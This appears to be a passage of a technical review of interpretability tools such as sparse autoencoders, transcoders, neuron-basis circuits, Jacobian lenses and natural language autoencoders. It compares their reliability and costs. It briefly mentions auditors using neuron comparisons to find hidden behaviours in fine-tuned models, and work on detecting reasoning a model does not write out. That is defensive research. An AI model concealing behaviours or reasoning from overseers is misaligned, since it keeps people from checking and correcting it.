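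The features of trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so an SAE can find accurate features for single words. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector every time a word occurred, the label scores fell almost to chance level.

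When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. A high average label score therefore isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, and training SAEs with several seeds is more informative.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma 2 2B, they forced each feature's decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), recognising a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and a fact-editing test (0.73 against 0.72).

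This result is less damaging than it appears. A cosine of 0.8 still lets a feature turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and editing from about 0.73 to 0.6, and only the single-feature test score barely changed. They suggest that among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance, which makes that test weak evidence on its own.

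### How attribution graphs change with the dictionary

McDougall and colleagues compared graphs from ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Gemma 3, using the acronym prompt "The National Data Authority (N" as an example. The CLT graph needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the output. Adding a skip path reduced the number of features needed for both kinds of dictionary.

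The review by Lindsey and colleagues includes a broader test of 260 prompts on GPT-2. CLTs again did better than per-layer transcoders, even with similar numbers of parameters. The reviewers suspect that skip paths failed to help on GPT-2 because they carry errors forward from earlier layers. The two groups used different models and measures, so neither result settles whether skip paths are worth having.

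The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of dictionary. The reviewers trained one set of GPT-2 transcoders further to preserve the model's predictions. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so a user who saw only one of these results would misjudge the effect.

The broad findings have held up well. Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups wrote their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original results. They also describe new findings, such as features in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that track where a clause ends. Changing those features changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence.

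The details are less consistent. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two co-authors had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, adjusting to the starting year in the prompt. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and found that several relevant features behaved differently from those neurons. One promoted mainly numbers above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

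Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from training the features to be sparse. They describe a similar conflict over addition. Kantamneni and colleagues had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. The reviewers explain that training a transcoder preserves information but can "shatter" geometric structure. A hundred more graphs from similar transcoders would probably show the same lookup table, so their agreement would be weak evidence about whether the helix exists.

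### Wrong labels and software errors

Researchers also share labels and software. Paulo and Belrose tested labels by having a language model use each one to predict which passages would activate the feature. The labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter scored below 0.62. People search Neuronpedia by label, so they could miss a feature whose label is wrong. For example, someone looking for the feature that predicts "8" could miss it because it is labeled "citation numbers".

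Software errors can be harder to spot, because wrong activations are lists of numbers just like correct ones. While validating interp-engine on more than 50 models, Lin found multiple incorrect outputs in other interpretability engines and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't identify the errors, so readers can't tell from it whether published results were affected. Training a second dictionary wouldn't necessarily expose such an error, since both dictionaries could learn from the same wrong activations.

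### Whether sharing makes faults easier to find

Privately trained dictionaries can have the same faults, but outsiders have little chance of finding them. Chanin and colleagues could document absorption across Gemma Scope because its weights were public, and their paper appeared within about two months of the release. Anyone can look up feature 1085 on Neuronpedia and check what activates it.

Sharing also makes replication easier. Lin credits open collaboration with helping the groups behind the 2025 review check one another's work efficiently. Neuronpedia has since featured a community tool for replicating interpretability papers and another for comparing features side by side.

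The argument that sharing a dictionary helps people find its faults is convincing, but someone still has to repeat the analyses in papers that already relied on the faulty features. Repeating an analysis with the same dictionary can catch a programming mistake or a misleading choice of examples, but it will reproduce any gap in the dictionary.

### Extra seeds, benchmarks and interventions

Releasing dictionaries trained from several random seeds lets users check directly for accidents of training. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for its crosscoders, its CLTs, and the SAEs and transcoders at four selected layers of each model, but only for one combination of width and sparsity in each set. At most layers, its single-layer dictionaries have only one seed.

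Training extra seeds of a narrow dictionary takes little additional compute, because they can all use the same activations. Extra seeds require more for wide SAEs and CLTs, where training the dictionary itself takes up much more of the compute.

Developers can also combine runs with different seeds into a single, more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights, with the aim of making a single run more stable.

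Benchmarks help with other faults. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEBench as the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEBench measures reconstruction, absorption, label accuracy and how well single features identify known concepts. Its other tests intervene on features, for example by suppressing some to check whether this removes one kind of knowledge without harming the rest.

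A dictionary can score well on benchmarks even if another training run would find mostly different features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, several benchmark scores were close to those of the larger run, but only 2% of the features had a strict match in the larger run's SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Dictionaries trained on very little data may therefore score well and still be a poor basis for claims about individual features.

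One score can also improve while another gets worse. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on unusually varied activations instead of random ones, label accuracy improved in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction generally got worse. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark now in SAELens, avoids part of the problem by testing SAEs on 16,000 artificial features whose correct directions are known, but it can't show whether a particular released dictionary has found the right features in a real model.

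Researchers can test a particular finding by intervening on the original model. If suppressing a Texas feature changes the answer from Austin to another state's capital, the feature's direction affects the model, whatever its label or score. But Korznikov and colleagues could also change a model's factual answers using near-random features, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the feature is the unit the model uses.

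A stricter experiment also checks for unintended changes. In the fact-editing test, a good intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. Researchers can compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size, then repeat the experiment with the matching feature from a dictionary trained with another seed. They can also try activation patching, which doesn't use a dictionary and so isn't affected by a dictionary's errors.

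## Whether interpretability still needs trained dictionaries

Even a dictionary that holds up across seeds and interventions is worth training only if no method that takes fewer resources does the same job. If researchers can get similar results from a model's own neurons or a simple classifier, each study would have put little work into dictionaries anyway, so the public suites save little. The releases may even have done some harm by drawing researchers to one method because it was ready-made.

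### Simpler ways to detect and steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared Gemma Scope's SAEs with simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs weren't competitive at steering the models or at detecting concepts in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

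A later reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, reaches the opposite conclusion about steering. SAE steering results depend heavily on which feature researchers pick and how strongly they apply it, so a poor score may be due to a badly chosen feature as much as a bad dictionary.

The evidence on detection is more one-sided. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported tests of classifiers for harmful requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations were close to perfect. Classifiers limited to a few SAE features did worse, and new SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a similar result from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression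 across 113 binary classification tasks.

After its experiments, DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, yet it released Gemma Scope 2 that December. These decisions are compatible because the detection results remove one reason for training dictionaries but don't affect their use for discovery or circuit tracing. Probes can't trace circuits, and they need labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for. A dictionary can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Neurons are a stronger alternative to dictionaries than probes are, because they don't need labelled examples either and researchers can trace circuits through them.

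### Circuits made of neurons

In most current models, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the layer's input and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $u_i$ measure how strongly the input points along two learned directions. SiLU acts as a gate, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinking large negative ones almost to zero. The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation, and $w_i$ is the vector it writes. Since $a_i$ can be positive or negative, a neuron can push the model in either of two opposite directions.

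Suppose only one neuron in a layer is active, with an activation of 5, and it writes the vector (0.6, −0.8). The layer's output is then (3, −4), so one neuron has changed both output numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron can change all 4,096 of them. Anyone who treats the output numbers as the model's units will conclude that all the units are active when only one neuron is.

Arora and Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, think earlier comparisons made this mistake. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of unit with Llama Scope's SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest scorers, replaced the others with their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

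Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that the circuit alone preserves. If the preference for "are" is 4 points in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged, and 3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. They also removed only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. A better scoring method eliminated the remaining difference. It freezes attention, normalization and the gates, similar to how circuit-tracer freezes the first two, and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. With this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Arora and colleagues also report supporting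 results on the two smaller Gemma 2 models, using Gemma Scope's SAEs.

They then traced the Dallas question on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, close to the 22 features in the saved Gemma graph. They sorted the 23 neurons into six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

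The result is strong for simple tasks and required no training, but it doesn't make circuits easy to read. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. When they also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Attribution graphs made from transcoders have the same problem.

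### Whether a neuron has one meaning

A small circuit is of limited use if each of its neurons has several meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that most neurons don't. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools on older models.

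The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, and says the figure changes with how far down the activation range one looks. The essay treats such cases as ordinary growth. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

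Some researchers were not persuaded by the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's figure could both be right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still know very little about how millions of them work together.

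*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, provides firmer evidence. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to predict the missing activations, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model. These predictions covered only strong activations, where the neurons are easiest to describe.

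In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

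Because this test concerns only what a neuron contributes at once, a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would pass. Tigges and colleagues found such a neuron, which is mostly for Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. So the 1% figure is compatible with the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features, and that which one depends on the context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restated this view in August. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

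Researchers also dispute how few neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's experts for each token, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They left one always-active part of the model untouched, however, and counting that part, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

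Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer for every token, which is too many for anyone to read. This doesn't contradict the result of Arora and colleagues. They needed 200 neurons to preserve one choice between two verbs, whereas inneratom-ai tried to preserve all of a model's predictions on ordinary text. A transcoder with a hundred active features per layer would probably fail this stricter test too.

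### What transcoders add to neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most direct comparison. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features were near copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its read and write directions were both close to those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for each. Piotrowski had helped write circuit-tracer, which depends on transcoders, so the criticism comes partly from someone who had worked with them.

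Such copies are a minority of the features in each dictionary, but they activate far more often than the rest. In the later layers of Gemma 3, they made up 58% of feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. Early layers had few of them.

Features that copy neurons also seem to be the most reliable part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At most widths, more than half of the features that appeared in both runs were copies of neurons. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 features to a million raised the number of shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer itself has 20,480 neuron sides, which are available without training a dictionary.

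Another test used the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input number changes each output number. If a transcoder works the way the layer does, their Jacobians should be similar. The transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The copies alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. So there is little evidence that the other features, which make up most of the dictionary, match the steps the layer takes, even when they have sensible labels.

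They also compared the two as working tools, after reducing each layer to its strongest neurons, typically about 50 per token.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Transcoders are clearly better |
| Keeping the model's predictions | Neurons are better, after training a small correction |
| Recognising a known concept with few units | Neurons match or beat all eight transcoders tested |
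| Clear meaning, strongest activations only | About equal |
| Clear meaning, full range of activations | Transcoders are better |
| A unit for a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders have one for 75.6% of phrases, neurons for almost none |
| Share of an attribution graph traced to the prompt | Gemma Scope is better than neurons; the TopK transcoders are not |

The best evidence for dictionaries comes from 1,500 two-word phrases that Shabalin and Piotrowski took from web text, each common enough for a model to learn but rare on its own. A layer with 10,000 neurons has too few to use one for every such phrase, while a dictionary with 262,000 features has enough. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model treats each phrase as a unit. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, single neurons matched about 20% of the phrases, so the advantage of dictionaries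 may shrink as such models become standard.

Dictionaries can also separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, all of them polysemantic. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that responded only to red. Even features that nearly copied a single neuron were active only about a third as often as that neuron, so some may pick out just one of its meanings.

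Neurons exist only in MLP layers, so reading the residual stream or explaining an attention pattern still requires a dictionary or some other method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only base models and did little with cross-layer transcoders, the type that gives the clearest graphs. On their evidence, a researcher tracing a circuit through a model's later layers should probably start with neurons and use transcoders for early layers or very specific concepts.

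These comparisons bear on the worry that the releases pushed the field toward one method. Arora and colleagues complain that recent work on circuits left out neuron activations as a baseline, and that even Ameisen and colleagues didn't report the simplest such baseline, their own tracing method with neurons in place of features. Ready-made dictionaries made this easy to skip. But the releases also gave researchers dictionaries to compare neurons against, and both Arora's team and Shabalin and Piotrowski used them. Otherwise, Shabalin and Piotrowski would have had to train 13 transcoders first.

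### What neurons save

Neurons need no training, but a researcher still has to find the texts that activate each one and label it. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each of 42 layers, or about 1.2 million neuron sides at two per neuron. The table compares them with a set of transcoders with 131,000 features per layer. The comparison uses the same training data and rental prices as the earlier estimates, and is based on the assumptions that finding examples takes a billion tokens of text and that each label costs a tenth of a cent.

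| Step | Neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | 1,430 GPU-hours, $3,900–5,700 |
| Finding example texts | 13 GPU-hours, $35–51 | 41 GPU-hours, $110–160 |
| Labels | 1.2 million, $1,200 | 5.5 million, $5,500 |
| Total | About $1,250 | $9,500–11,400 |

Using neurons instead of trained dictionaries would cut the fixed cost by a factor of eight or nine, and nearly all of the remaining cost would be for labelling. Better labels could raise it again, because agents that run experiments on each neuron, as Goodfire's did, must cost far more than a tenth of a cent per label. At ten cents a label, describing every neuron in Gemma 2 9B would cost about $120,000, which is the lower estimate for repeating the whole of Gemma Scope. Groups would still have good reason to share labels rather than each pay that much.

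Neuronpedia began to do this in November 2026, when it published neurons for nine models alongside 1.3 million explanations from its community. These explanations cover at most about 15% of the 8.6 million neurons. The nine models will also be easier to study than others, so researchers will still have some reason to prefer supported models, but it should be a weaker one. Someone who picks an unsupported model can trace a circuit on the first day and label only the few hundred neurons that appear in it.

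Using neurons avoids the most training in studies that would otherwise need several dictionaries. Neuron 500 in a base model is still neuron 500 after fine-tuning, whereas separately trained dictionaries number their features differently. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Crosscoders also compare models but must be trained on each pair. Comparing neurons directly should also work for checkpoints.

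Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on the tasks where SAEs had given disappointing results. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword or similarity searches. If a group has labelled examples and only needs a detector, a probe is still the better choice.

Using neurons also saves memory. Building a graph from them requires only the model, while the encoders and decoders of the large cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B take up about 170 GB.

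### The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders

Anthropic, whose researchers devised attribution graphs, has moved away from trying to break a whole model into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Two of the tools Anthropic has shared since May suit that aim better than a dictionary, and they differ greatly in what they require for each new model.

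Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July. It turns an activation into a list of words that the model is disposed to use, including some that never reach the output. On the Dallas prompt, a user would hope to see "Texas" partway through the model. To make a lens, researchers compute Jacobians at a large number of token positions and average them, which gives one fixed linear map per layer:

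$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J_\ell^{(k)}$$

where $J_\ell^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian for layer $\ell$ at position $k$. This takes forward and backward passes through the model but no dictionary training, and the readout is already in words, so nobody has to label it.

Making a lens for a model seems to take little work. Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models in July, within days of the paper, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. By comparison, only 18 models had ready-made transcoders in May 2026, a year after circuit-tracer came out. Neuronpedia also asked for contributions covering larger models and other model families.

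Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a separate Jacobian for each group and learn how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. This takes a little training but still produces one map per layer, and it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Either lens can suggest that the model is representing Texas, but neither shows which parts of the model produced that representation. The lenses therefore replace dictionaries for reading a model but not for tracing its circuits.

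*Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* offers another first step that takes little compute. It uses an old statistical method to find directions along which activations are usually small and occasionally large, a sign that a direction stands for something specific. The paper suggests trying this before training a large SAE.

Natural language autoencoders again require up-front training, in this case of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in ordinary text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An SAE also encodes and rebuilds an activation, but it uses a list of feature strengths instead of text. Text is much easier to read than a list of features, and it can describe a combination of ideas that no single label covers. But a fluent description can contain false statements even when the reconstruction is good.

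Both networks have to be trained on the activations of one particular model, and perhaps of one layer. Neuronpedia publishes a verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B and another for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama verbalizer's file name includes "L53", presumably for layer 53. If this verbalizer is as large as Llama 3.3 70B itself, it takes up about 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter, while an SAE with 65,000 features for one layer of the same model takes up 2 GB. Users also have to generate a passage of text for every activation they want to read, which takes more compute than using an SAE.

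Outsiders can train small natural language autoencoders. Andy Xu, a volunteer, trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team found that it worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but they couldn't get it to reproduce more complex results such as planning in poetry.
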